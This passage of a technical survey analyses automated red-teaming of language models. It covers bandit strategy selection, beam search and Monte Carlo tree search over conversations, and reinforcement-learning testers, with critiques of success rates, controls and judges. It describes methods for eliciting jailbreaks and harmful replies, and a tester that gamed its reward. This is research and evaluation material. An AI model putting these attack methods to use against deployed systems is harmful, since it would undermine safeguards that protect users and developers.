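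*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate. It usually starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it updates the distribution after every pull. To choose an arm, it draws one random value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The chance that it picks an arm therefore equals the probability, given the results so far, that the arm is the best.

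Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, show that UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For *c* = √2, their bound works out as

regret ≤ Σ (8 · ln *n* / Δᵢ + 2), summed over the arms that are not the best

With the 40% and 20% strategies, the regret bound is 278 after 1,000 pulls. But a tester who used the worse strategy every time would have a regret of only 200, so the bound is uninformative until about 1,500 pulls. Actual regret can be much lower than the bound. However, any rule that does well on all problems of this kind must, in the long run, pull the weaker strategy at least about 11 · ln *n* times, which is about 75 when *n* is 1,000.

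### Most successes, the best strategy or every strategy that works

Low-regret rules are designed to produce as many successes as possible during the test. They suit a developer who collects failing conversations as training data, or a tester who wants to find a failure for each of many goals, but other aims need different rules.

In *best-arm identification*, the tester spends its budget on exploration and then recommends one strategy. This helps with finding failures later, on new goals. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use medical trials to show how this differs from problems where losses during exploration matter. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment is a loss. A company testing face creams cares only about the quality of the cream it finally sells. Best-arm identification resembles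 the face cream trial, and its measure is *simple regret*, the gap between the best arm and the recommended one.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the lower the regret a rule guarantees during the test, the higher its simple regret may be. A low-regret rule soon stops using arms that look weak, so it gathers little evidence that they are weak. With UCB, simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of *n*, whereas pulling all arms equally makes it shrink exponentially. This result is about long tests, and rules like UCB can still give the better recommendation with small or moderate budgets.

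A tester can't tell from a low expected simple regret how good a particular recommendation is, which is why *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls the measure "unverifiable". A tester who needs assurance can use a fixed-confidence method, which keeps pulling arms until it can identify one within a chosen distance of the best, with a chosen probability of error. The number of pulls is then not fixed in advance.

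A *thresholding bandit* looks for every arm whose success rate is above a set level, such as 10%. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares this task to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass, and finding the best arms to a contest. The method suits mapping which strategies a target is vulnerable to. It can also support a verdict, if the developer's standard is that no listed strategy may work more than 10% of the time. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, minimise the expected number of misclassified arms. That is reasonable for a map, where one mistake among fifty strategies matters little. But one mistake can reverse a verdict, so a verdict needs a limit on the probability of any error, which the fixed-confidence version of the problem provides.

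Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe two further variants. One estimates every arm's success rate as accurately as possible, giving more pulls to arms with more variable results. These rates measure how often each strategy succeeds, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. The other variant rewards only items the tester has not found before, so an arm can be excellent for a few pulls and then useless. This is closer to mapping failure types than a plain bandit, which gives the same reward every time the same failure is found.

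### Red-Bandit: ten styles and a missing control

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose among ten styles of writing, such as slang and technical language. Each style has its own message generator, a small add-on to the language model Mistral-7B. In training, the generators were rewarded for messages that a safety classifier rated unsafe, so no queries to the target were needed. In the test, the bandit picks a style, that style's generator writes a message for the current goal, and a classifier's rating of the target's reply becomes the bandit's reward. The bandit uses either UCB with *c* = √2 or epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1.

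On GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on 29.8% of goals with one attempt per goal and on 93.3% with ten. Epsilon-greedy scored 36.6% and 85.6%. Repetition alone could produce the UCB version's improvement. If all goals were equally hard, ten independent attempts with a 29.8% chance each would succeed on 1 − 0.702¹⁰ = 97% of them. Real goals differ in difficulty, which lowers that figure, so whether the bandit learned anything can't be determined from the 93.3% alone. Testing this requires a control that makes ten attempts with the same generators but picks the styles at random.

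Ziakas and colleagues report a control with random styles only for single attempts on a different target, Llama 3.1 8B. Random choice succeeded on 55.8% of the 104 test goals and epsilon-greedy on 58.7%, a difference of three goals that could easily be due to chance. When they used the base model without the trained add-ons, the bandit raised success from 38.5% to 50.9%, or by 13 goals. Training the generators while still choosing styles at random raised success more, from 38.5% to 55.8%.

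Another reason to doubt these results is that the tests counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Ziakas and colleagues reject GPT-4o as a judge because, they say, it classified some successful attacks as safe. In their example, the target answered a request about stealing a car with a general outline for studying vehicle theft and its prevention, so GPT-4o's verdict of "safe" seems at least as reasonable as theirs.

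They also suggest that the bandit's choices reveal which styles a target is most vulnerable to, but those choices are an unreliable guide because a rule can maximise successes without measuring every arm well. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang for 46% of its attempts, while UCB used it for 7%, less than random choice would have, so one of the two rules must be giving a poor picture of the target's weaknesses.

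A much larger experiment does show a benefit from choosing well. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, gave bandits 70 known methods for altering a harmful request and tested them on 15 open-weight models, with one message per conversation. The bandits were trained on 9,036 requests and then tested on 1,239 new ones. With one attempt per request, Thompson sampling beat random choice by 37 percentage points. The advantage was smaller with more attempts, as one would expect, because several random attempts are likely to include a good method. Success fell sharply when the bandits started on the new requests without this training.

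Those 9,036 learning pulls would also have been enough to try each method about 129 times and keep the best. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests can make this simpler plan pick a bad method. They constructed an order in which it settled on a method that worked 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. But a tester can shuffle the requests first. With 129 tries in random order, the standard error of each method's success rate is at most 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to avoid such a mistake.

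### Combinations of ingredients

A bandit that has to try every arm separately can handle 10 or 70 of them, but not millions. A *contextual bandit* learns to predict success from a description of each arm, so each result also informs its predictions for similar arms. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used one to combine harmful requests with tactics. Earlier researchers had collected 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from the internet, which make about 672 million possible pairs.

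On each trial, the program draws 500 combinations at random. It represents each ingredient by ten numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A neural network with 2,201 weights predicts each combination's reward and how uncertain the prediction is, and Thompson sampling picks one. A second language model turns that combination into a message, the target answers, a judge model scores the result, and the program updates the network's weights. The program then blocks any combination that succeeded, so it can't raise its score by repeating it.

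Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per target with two versions of the bandit, one set to explore more and one to exploit more. Their control combined ingredients at random and used the same message writer, judge and number of trials. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the number of different requests among the successes.

| Target | Random | More exploration | More exploitation |
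|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

This is good evidence that the bandit learned something useful about the targets. It also shows how the aims conflict. Against Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version had almost three times as many successes as the exploring version, but they came from fewer distinct requests. It used each successful request about four times on average, and its successful messages were more alike. A developer who wants training data might prefer the exploiting version, but the exploring version is better for mapping the target's weaknesses.

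The paper's most striking score is weaker evidence. On HarmBench, the trained bandit succeeded on 93.4% of goals against Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. But it had up to 150 attempts at each goal, and the comparison doesn't include random combination with the same number of attempts. All these tests also used single messages rather than multi-turn conversations.

### Pulls inside a conversation

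The basic bandit model assumes that pulling an arm doesn't change any arm's chance of success, but in a conversation, each message changes the chances of every later message. In the earlier four-message example, a bandit that treats "prepare" and "ask" as two arms would learn to avoid "prepare", because preparing never succeeds by itself.

Some bandit rules allow for changing rewards, but they don't solve the problem of rewards that depend on the tester's earlier choices. They compare the tester's successes with what a single arm would have earned over the same sequence of rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that this comparison is hard to interpret in such cases, because a player who had stuck to one arm would have faced different rewards, just as a tester who had asked the direct question every time would have had a different conversation.

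The usual solution is to treat each whole run as one pull. Unless the target remembers earlier conversations, the runs are independent and the bandit model applies again. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) did this in *RedTWIZ*, for a contest in which teams attacked and defended AI coding assistants. Their bandit chose among seven strategies, each lasting five turns. In simulations, they spread 200 runs evenly over the strategies, then let each bandit rule choose the strategies for another 200.

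On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continuing to spread the runs evenly gave a success rate of 29%, compared with 57% for epsilon-greedy, 65.5% for UCB and 70.5% for Thompson sampling. On Llama 3.1 8B, Horal and colleagues report 78% for the even spread and 84% or 85% for the three bandit rules. But the successes they list for each strategy in the even spread add up to 164 of 200, or 82%, which leaves a gain of two or three points that is within chance. A bandit can't improve on an even spread by more than the gap between the best strategy's success rate and the average, and most strategies worked well on Llama, so choosing among them could make little difference.

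Treating a whole run as one pull takes many messages. Each of these pulls used five and returned only one result, success or failure. The bandit didn't update on the replies along the way and couldn't change strategy mid-run. Applying UCB at each branching point of a conversation, as some tree searches do, avoids this. In the four-message example, a direct question works 10% of the time and a prepared one 22.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 130 runs of each, or 390 messages.

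Longer runs also distort the comparison. The prepared question succeeds more than twice as often per run as the direct question, but it uses two messages, and asking the direct question in two fresh conversations succeeds 19% of the time. A bandit that doesn't account for run length will therefore favour long strategies.

### Changing targets and rare failures

Developers update their models, sometimes because of what testers found. Suppose a strategy worked in 80 of its first 100 pulls and an update then blocks it completely. Its overall success rate stays above 40% for almost 100 more pulls, so an epsilon-greedy tester will keep preferring it to a strategy that still works 40% of the time. In the contest, the overall score of Horal and colleagues fell from 34.9% in the second tournament to 12.3% in the third, after the defenders strengthened their models.

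Results from one model can still be a useful starting point for testing another. Zymet and colleagues trained their exploiting bandit on Mistral-7B and used it on Llama-3-70B without further learning. It succeeded 25.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for random combination and 45.0% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself.

The Exp3 rule chooses arms at random, with probabilities that shift towards those that have done well, and doesn't assume that success rates are fixed. Its regret, measured against the best single arm over the whole period, is at most √(2*nK* ln *K*) for *K* arms and *n* pulls. This bound is weak when there are many arms. Shukla and colleagues, who included Exp3 in their tests, had 70 methods and 9,036 learning pulls. With those numbers, the bound allows an average success rate up to 26 percentage points below that of the best method.

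Bandits also learn little when the target model rarely fails. Suppose a tester has ten strategies, each of which works less than once in a thousand tries. After 1,000 pulls, the tester can expect less than one success. UCB will have pulled each arm about 100 times, leaving each with a bonus of about 0.37. If one arm then succeeds, its success rate rises by only 0.01, so UCB gives it about five extra pulls before its score falls back to the level of the others. The tester is in effect choosing at random. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 instead overreacts to the success, giving 91% of its pulls to the arm that happened to succeed until another arm succeeds.

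When there are too many arms for the budget, UCB can try them all almost equally often, even if failures are common. Horal and colleagues saw this when they used a second bandit to choose among ten categories of malicious software. UCB gave every category between 8.7% and 11.6% of the runs, so they used epsilon-greedy instead. When failures are rare, changing the selection rule doesn't help, because the results contain almost no information about which arm is better. A judge that gives partial credit for near misses can add some information, as long as the strategies that come close are also the ones that eventually succeed.

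## Tree search: branching, going back and pruning conversations

A bandit that counts a whole run as one pull doesn't use the replies along the way. A tester who can rewind can instead search a tree of possible conversations by trying several messages at the same point, continuing from the replies that look promising and dropping the others.

### The conversation tree and its cost

Each node of the tree is a conversation history, and the root is the empty history. Each branch adds one message and the target's reply to the history. If the same message gets a different reply on a second try, that makes another branch.

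The tree grows quickly. A tester who tries three messages at every node for five turns sends 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 messages to the target. *Beam search* limits this growth by *pruning*. After each turn, it ranks the new histories by score, keeps the best few and never extends the rest. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a width of four, the search sends 3 messages on the first turn, 9 on the second and 4 × 3 = 12 on each of the last three, or 48 in all. A sixth turn would add 12 messages, compared with 729 for the full tree.

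Pruning can discard the conversation that would have scored highest. Suppose the judge scores histories from 0 to 10. Two of the three opening messages are blunt and score 3, but nothing that follows them scores above 4. The third opening is harmless and scores 0. Its follow-ups score 1, but one of them would lead to a 9 on the third turn. The search keeps all three openings after the first turn. After the second turn, it has six histories that score 3 or 4 and three that score 1, so it keeps four of the six and never reaches the 9. Its results don't show that it missed a better conversation. The preparatory message in the earlier four-message example could be pruned in the same way.

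A width of nine would have kept the harmless opening but required 27 messages per turn. Even a wide beam can be less varied than its width suggests, because the surviving histories often share earlier turns. With a width of four, all the surviving histories can have the same opening by the third turn.

### Beam search on prompts and on conversations

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) is an early use of beam search in red teaming, applied to single prompts. In each round, a language model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. A second model discards variations that have drifted from the goal before the target sees them. The target answers the rest, the second model scores the answers, and the program keeps the ten best prompts. The search stops at the first top score or after ten rounds. Because the target reads each prompt in a fresh conversation, the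 test is multi-step but not multi-turn. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) formally describes the same procedure as a beam search.

On GPT-4 Turbo, the method succeeded on 84% of 50 harmful requests and used 22.5 messages per request on average. Without the topic filter, it succeeded on 72% and used 55.4 messages, because prompts that had drifted off the goal took up places in the beam. This version still pruned by score, so the comparison doesn't measure what pruning by score loses.

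Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though the program restarted up to 40 times and used 33.1 messages per request. This is weaker evidence for branching than it seems, because the experiment compared a tree with chains so short that they hardly had a chance to develop. Even if all the messages had gone to the requests that failed, each of those would have received about 64, or fewer than two per restart. A restart probably ended as soon as the filter rejected its only prompt.

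*Tempest* (2025) extended beam search to multi-turn testing by making each node a whole conversation. It keeps only conversations in which the target has complied at least partly. A rule like this would discard a conversation that has so far contained only harmless preparation. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) also prunes low-scoring branches, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses pruned conversation trees to train a tester.

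Jao and Lampinen ran a better-controlled test of beam search on conversations. Their search keeps four branches, tries two messages from each and lasts twelve turns, sending 96 messages to the target in total. They compared it with Petri, whose tester decides for itself when to go back, and cut off each Petri audit once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They tested 18 behaviours on three sizes of the open-weight model Gemma 3, with ten audits for each combination.

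A version of the search that chose which four branches to keep at random still beat Petri, by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on the other two, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking the branches with a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts later judge scores from the target's activations, added another 0.06 to 0.10. Ranking them with Claude Opus 4.8 worked about as well but took 288 extra model calls per audit. Most of the gain over Petri therefore came from keeping several conversations going at once rather than from choosing well among them.

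### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) can, because it keeps the whole tree and decides afresh each time where to extend it. For every message it has tried at a node, the standard version, which *GLIDE* (2026) describes, stores how often the search has gone that way and the average reward that followed. It repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

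1. *Selection.* The program starts at the root and follows the highest-rated message at each node until it reaches a history with an untried message. It reads the stored replies, so this step costs no messages to the target.
2. *Expansion.* It sends an untried message and adds the resulting history to the tree.
3. *Simulation.* It plays out the rest of the conversation with quickly chosen messages, and the judge scores the outcome.
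4. *Backing up.* It adds this score to the record of every node on the path back to the root.

The rating in the selection step is usually *UCT* (upper confidence bounds for trees), which applies the UCB rule for bandits separately at each node:

score = *W* / *N* + λ · √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

*N* is the number of times the search has tried the message, *W* is the total reward that followed, *N*ₚ is the number of visits to the node where the choice arises, and λ sets how much the search explores.

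Suppose a search has completed ten iterations, six opening with a direct question and four with a preparation. Each opening has led to one failure, which in the preparation's case came after a later question. With λ = 1, the direct question scores 0.17 + 0.62 = 0.79 and the preparation scores 0.25 + 0.76 = 1.01, so the search takes the preparation branch. If this iteration also ends in a failure, the preparation's record rises to two failures in five iterations, even though the failure came a message later.

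The simulation step requires many messages to the target. In a five-turn conversation, an iteration that adds a first message requires five, and one that adds a second message requires four. The 48 messages used in the whole beam search are enough for only three iterations of the first kind plus eight of the second. Many programs therefore simulate only a turn or two, or replace the simulation with an estimate.

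When there are many possible messages, trying each one even once can use up the budget. *PUCT* (predictor upper confidence tree) adds a prior *P*, a guess made in advance about how promising each message is:

score = *W* / *N* + *c* · *P* · √*N*ₚ / (1 + *N*)

The average *W* / *N* counts as zero for an untried message unless the program sets another starting value. After 16 visits to a node, with *c* = 1, an untried message with a prior of 0.5 scores 2, while one with a prior of 0.05 scores 0.2. The search won't try the second message as long as any other message scores higher. A good prior therefore lets the search send many fewer messages to the target, but a bad one can keep it away from the best branch for its whole budget.

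MCTS is usually used to choose a move. For example, *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) uses it to decide which language model should answer next in a dialogue, picking the option with the highest estimated value once the iterations are over. A tester who wants a single failure doesn't need to choose a move and can report the worst conversation anywhere in the tree.

### Published uses of Monte Carlo tree search

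*Kov* (Moss, 2024) reported the highest-scoring result in this way. The program searched for strings to add to a single harmful request. It ran most of the search on an open-weight model and sent only ten queries to the real target, GPT-3.5. It succeeded on all five test requests, but three of them also worked without any added text, and an earlier method without tree search succeeded on four. The strings failed on GPT-4.

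*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied UCT to conversations of up to five turns. The search picks a strategy, and a language model writes the message. After each reply, the program also sends the target the original harmful request as a side question, which it leaves out of the conversation history. The reward is 1 if the judge, GPT-4o, finds the answer to the side question unsafe. This directly tests whether the conversation so far has made the target receptive to the request, but it requires a second message per turn.

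On HarmBench, MUSE had an ASR of 6% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% against GPT-4o and 78.5% against Qwen2.5-7B. It averaged 37.8% over five targets, compared with 20.9% for the better of two earlier multi-turn methods. Yan and colleagues tested MUSE without each of its three groups of strategies but not without the tree search, so the search's share of the improvement is unknown.

They report an average of 26 model calls per successful attack on Claude, but this average must cover only the successful searches. If it included the failed ones, a 6% success rate would imply fewer than two calls per request, and a single five-turn conversation needs more than that.

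Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, searched conversations that combine text and images. They allowed 30 iterations, ten turns and two messages per node, and simulated one turn ahead. Their version of PUCT rates a branch partly by its average reward and partly by the best score found anywhere below it. The ASR ranged from 52% on GPT-5-mini to 100% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They report testing 60 goals, but two of the seven ASR figures, 73.77% and 98.21%, don't correspond to a whole number of goals out of 60, so the number of goals must have varied.

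This study does compare tree search with a simpler search that follows a single line of conversation. Against GPT-4o, the tree search reached the judge's top score on 46 of 60 goals, and the simpler search on 28. However, Huang and colleagues don't say that the two used the same number of messages. Thirty iterations take about 60 messages to the target, and up to 240 if the target keeps refusing, whereas a ten-turn conversation without retries takes ten. As with Red-Bandit, repetition alone could account for the gain. Three separate conversations, each with a 47% chance of success, would succeed on up to 85% of goals, compared with 77% for the tree search.

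Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, use PUCT to search for combinations of eight categories of rewriting. The search goes up to eight rewrites deep and uses at most 50 nodes per request. This too is a multi-step search that sends every prompt in a fresh conversation. PUCT's prior combines the tester model's confidence in its own wording with the probability that the target's answer will not open with a refusal.

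Li and Song use what the search finds to train both a tester and a more resistant target, and they judge the search by how well the trained target resists attacks. Replacing the search with random rewriting raised the ASR against that target by 20.7%, while replacing the prior with equal weights raised it by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that the search produced better training material than random rewriting, but it doesn't show how many more failures the search would find in a fixed target.

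### Scoring progress before there is a failure

Tree search beats repeated independent conversations only if it has a way to identify which unfinished conversations are worth continuing. As with bandits, a reward of 1 or 0 gives no guidance until the first failure. Partial credit helps only if a high score early in a conversation predicts a failure later.

One remedy is to predict later scores, as the probes do. Probes are trained on examples of failures, and a target that rarely fails provides few. Jao and Lampinen therefore trained probes on audits of the smallest Gemma 3 model and used them to search the larger ones. These probes did as well as probes trained on the larger models. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, searches using the small model's probes reached an average peak score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 when the surviving conversations were chosen at random.

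The search also has to combine the scores below a node. Suppose five continuations of one history score 0.5 each, and five continuations of another score 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The first history has the higher average, but the second contains the failure the tester wants. Ranking by the best score, as LLaVAShield partly does, favours the second history. This ranking is also much more sensitive to the judge's mistakes than averaging is, because one wrongly high score makes a branch look excellent, and later low scores never lower its best score.

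### Picking the best of many noisy scores

A search that scores many replies can report a false success even if its judge is fairly accurate. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as failures, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 10%, in a single conversation of five harmless replies, and 1 − 0.98⁹⁶, or 86%, in a beam search that scores 96 harmless replies. If the tester reports success whenever the judge marks any reply as a failure, most searches of this size will report success against a target that gave only harmless replies.

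The same thing happens with graded scores. If *s*ᵢ is the correct score of reply *i* and *e*ᵢ is the judge's error, which averages zero, then

E[max over *i* of (*s*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ)] ≥ max over *i* of *s*ᵢ

The reply with the highest score tends to be one that the judge overrated. If fifty replies all deserve 0.30 and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest score will be about 0.52 on average.

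Jao and Lampinen report the highest score in each audit, so their figures probably include some inflation of this kind. The inflation should affect their ranked and random searches about equally, since both score 96 replies. The comparison with Petri is less reliable because it matches the number of tokens rather than the number of scored replies.

The remedy is to judge the chosen conversation again and report only the new score. In the example with 96 harmless replies, a second judge with the same error rate and independent errors would reduce the chance of a false report from 86% to 1.7%. But errors are often not independent, because a model that misreads a reply once will probably misread it again. The second judge should therefore be a different model or a person. Li and Song used GPT-4 during the search and GPT-4o for the reported results. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 for both,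 but they also labelled the answers themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and found similar results.

In LLaVAShield and MUSE, GPT-4o judged replies both during the search and in the final count. Yan and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three people on 500 randomly chosen replies and found 88.8% agreement. This figure slightly overstates the agreement, because they chose the cut-off between safe and unsafe that maximized it on those same replies. Agreement on a random sample is also weak evidence of how accurate the judge is on the replies a search selects, because the search favors replies that the judge mistakenly scores high.

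A confirmed failure may still be rare. Suppose a search tries 48 final messages, each with a 2% chance of producing a failure. It finds at least one failure 62% of the time, and the message that produced it has succeeded in its only trial. To estimate how often that message produces a failure from the same conversation history, the tester has to resend it from that history many times and leave the original success out of the count. Replaying the whole conversation from the start is a harder test, because the target's early replies may change and the later messages may no longer fit them.

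Resampling matters most when the search ran the target at temperature zero, as MUSE and LLaVAShield did. At this setting, a model always picks its most probable next word. This makes a search easier to repeat, but a path that works every time at temperature zero may work only occasionally at the settings that users get.

### What convergence theorems promise

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced UCT in 2006, proved that the probability of it choosing anything but the best first move goes to zero as the number of iterations grows. The theorem requires a limited number of moves at each node, a maximum run length, bounded rewards, enough exploration, and probabilities that don't change during the search. A tester can meet most of these conditions by fixing the list of messages, the number of turns and the version of the target.

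These searches run too few iterations to explore most of the tree. Li and Song's eight categories and eight steps allow 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, sequences, but their limit of 50 nodes is too small to fill even the first two levels, which contain 8 + 64 = 72. In LLaVAShield, 30 iterations add at most 30 histories, exactly enough to fill the first four of the tree's ten levels. At these budgets, the result depends mostly on which messages the language model proposes, how good the prior is and what the judge rewards early on, and the theorem covers none of these factors.

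Even with an unlimited budget, the search is guaranteed to find only the best result among the messages on the tester's list, as scored by its judge. More iterations won't help if the tester's language model never proposes the message that would work. If the judge consistently gives its highest score to some harmless kind of reply, the search will converge on that kind of reply.

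## Testers that learn from past conversations

Most tree searches start from scratch with every goal, without using what earlier searches revealed about the target. A tester can instead learn from its past runs to write better messages. This training takes thousands of queries, so it makes sense only if the tester is then used for enough tests.

### Training on whole runs

The tester here is a language model, and its weights determine how probable each possible message is. *Policy-gradient* training lets the tester hold many conversations, scores each run, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring runs more probable. If *R* is the reward for a run and ∇ means the direction of change in the tester's weights, the rule is

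∇ E[*R*] = E[*R* · ∇ log *p*(run)]

log *p*(run) = Σ log π(*u*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁) + Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

The first sum covers the tester's messages *u*ₜ, which it writes with probability π, and the second covers the target's replies *a*ₜ. The tester's weights appear only in the first sum, so the second drops out of the gradient. The tester can therefore learn from sampled replies and their scores without access to the target's probabilities.

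Single rewards make noisy updates. *Group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which most of the testers below use in some form, samples several runs for the same goal and scores each against the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the target fails in two of eight runs, which earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the run's *advantage*, which is +1.73 for the two runs and −0.58 for the other six. Training then makes the tester's words in the two runs more probable and its words in the other six less probable. It also limits how much one update can change any probability.

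If all eight runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the tester learns nothing from that goal. If a target fails once in 1,000 runs, a group of 32 runs contains a failure only 3% of the time. Researchers get around this by first training the tester on example conversations, or by using a graded reward. Huang and colleagues, in one of their tasks, rewarded the tester according to the probability that the target would admit to a mistake. Computing this reward requires access to the target's token probabilities.

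### Which message deserves the credit

Basic GRPO gives every message in a run the same advantage. If a run of five messages ends in failure, the first message gets as much credit as the fifth, even if it contributed nothing. If the run does not end in failure, messages that prepared the ground well are penalized as much as the clumsy question that wasted them. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI agents that make long series of tool calls.

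These errors largely average out over many runs, because a useful message appears more often in runs that end in failure. Better credit assignment mainly lets the tester learn the same thing from fewer queries.

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each message contributes by deleting one earlier exchange from a finished run, keeping the tester's last message and sampling a new final reply. In runs that had ended in failure, 47.1% of these deletions removed the failure. This fits Wei, Lee and Erichson's earlier finding that about half of the tester's messages were enough.

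The measurement is rough. If the last message causes the failure 80% of the time with the full history, the failure will disappear in 20% of reruns even when the deleted exchange was useless. The method can also miss useful messages. When two messages have the same effect, the failure still occurs after either one is deleted, so both look redundant.

He and colleagues then used these deletions in training. In runs that ended in failure, their method moves credit towards the exchanges whose deletion lowers the judge's score most. In the other runs, it puts more blame on messages that strayed from the goal or were unusual for that stage of a successful run. It also penalises any message that the target refuses. Its ASR was about 25% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best reinforcement learning method they compared it with. However, the deletions require extra queries, so a five-message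 run that ends in failure needs nine queries instead of five.

Some methods assign credit with less compute. *MJ* (2026) computes a separate group-relative advantage for each turn. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes other methods that use a language model to judge each turn, or that derive a turn's credit from changes in the trained model's log-probabilities.

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports that assigning credit more precisely was not what improved training for tool-using agents. A program checks the final result of those agents' work, so the finding may not carry over to conversations, where a model judges each reply. *SEMA* (2026) simplifies the learning problem by training a tester to write all its messages in advance. This leaves much less to explore, but the tester can't react to a refusal.

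### What trained testers found that static tests missed

In December 2025 Huang and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Stanford University, compared trained testers with simpler ones. They sort methods into three families by how the tester uses the target:

- *Prior knowledge only*: the tester is a fixed list of tests, or an untrained language model with a description of the behaviour to look for.
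- *Offline interaction*: the tester learns from stored conversations. Theirs learned to work backwards from a target's reply to the message that had produced it, using 140,000 conversations for each target.
- *Online interaction*: the tester sends its own messages to the target and learns from the results by reinforcement learning.

The study had three tasks. In 73 cases, the tester tried to make the target take back a correct answer. In 20 cases, it tried to get a reply that ignored a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. In the remaining 574, it tried to make the target produce or endorse a harmful statement. The online testers were versions of Qwen3-4B, a model smaller than any of the five targets, and wrote either one message or two.

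The table shows success rates averaged over the five targets: Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

| Tester | Taking back a correct answer | Ignoring a preference | Harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published static tests | 4.4% | 25.0% | Not tested |
| Untrained model | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline | 10.4% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Online, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
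| Online, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The study's headline figures for online testers are 45%, 19% and 77%, with "a few thousand queries". They are slightly higher than the figures in any single row because each comes from whichever of the two online testers did better on that target.

On the first task, the static tests found no failures in three of the five targets. In a fourth, Qwen3 32B, they found one failure in 73 cases, while the two-message tester succeeded 20.6% of the time. On the second task, the static tests outperformed the trained testers on average and on three of the five targets. They had lost most of their effectiveness only against the two largest Qwen3 models, finding one failure in 20 cases for each. So static tests can lose effectiveness quickly, but how quickly depends on the behaviour being tested.

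On harmful statements, the tester trained to send two messages did worse than the one-message tester on four of the five targets. On Qwen3 14B, it succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 96% for one message. When the researchers trained testers to write one, two or three messages against Mistral, each extra message lowered both the success rate and the number of successes per query. They suspect that credit becomes harder to assign, and that the untrained model tends to use direct approaches and so rarely tries the indirect ones that need several turns. Both explanations concern the tester's training, so the result doesn't show that these targets are safer in longer conversations.

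The online testers also tended to settle on one pattern. On the first task, every message that the one-message tester wrote for a given target followed the same pattern, while the static tests used at least three. A tester trained on one of the 73 cases still succeeded on about 30% of them on average, so the weaknesses it exploits are general. Such testers are useful for finding failures but poor at showing the range of failures. Testers trained on different single cases settled on different patterns, though some of these patterns rarely worked.

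The harmful-statement task shows how a tester can learn to increase its reward without eliciting harmful replies. The reward depended partly on how closely the target's reply matched a given harmful sentence. Llama 3.1 8B produced the sentence in 90.9% of cases, but the judge found harm in only 59.5%. A target could, for example, quote the sentence to condemn it.

### Four ways to store what a tester learns

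Other researchers have trained strategies and wording separately, learned from trees of conversations, steered an unchanged model, or kept written notes. The gains in the table come from different targets, judges and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What changes with learning | Signal | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning (August 2025) | One model that picks strategies and one that writes messages | Harm score of each reply, minus that of the tester's message | 31% to 75%, compared with one level |
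| DialTree (October 2025) | The weights of one tester | 1 if any reply in the run is a failure, otherwise 0 | 37% to 81.5%, compared with training on examples alone |
| Steering policy (October 2025) | A small network that steers an unchanged model | Judge's score for every turn of stored conversations | 61% to 66% |
| Dual-level agent (April 2025) | Written notes | The agent's own view of whether a run succeeded | 80% to 87% |

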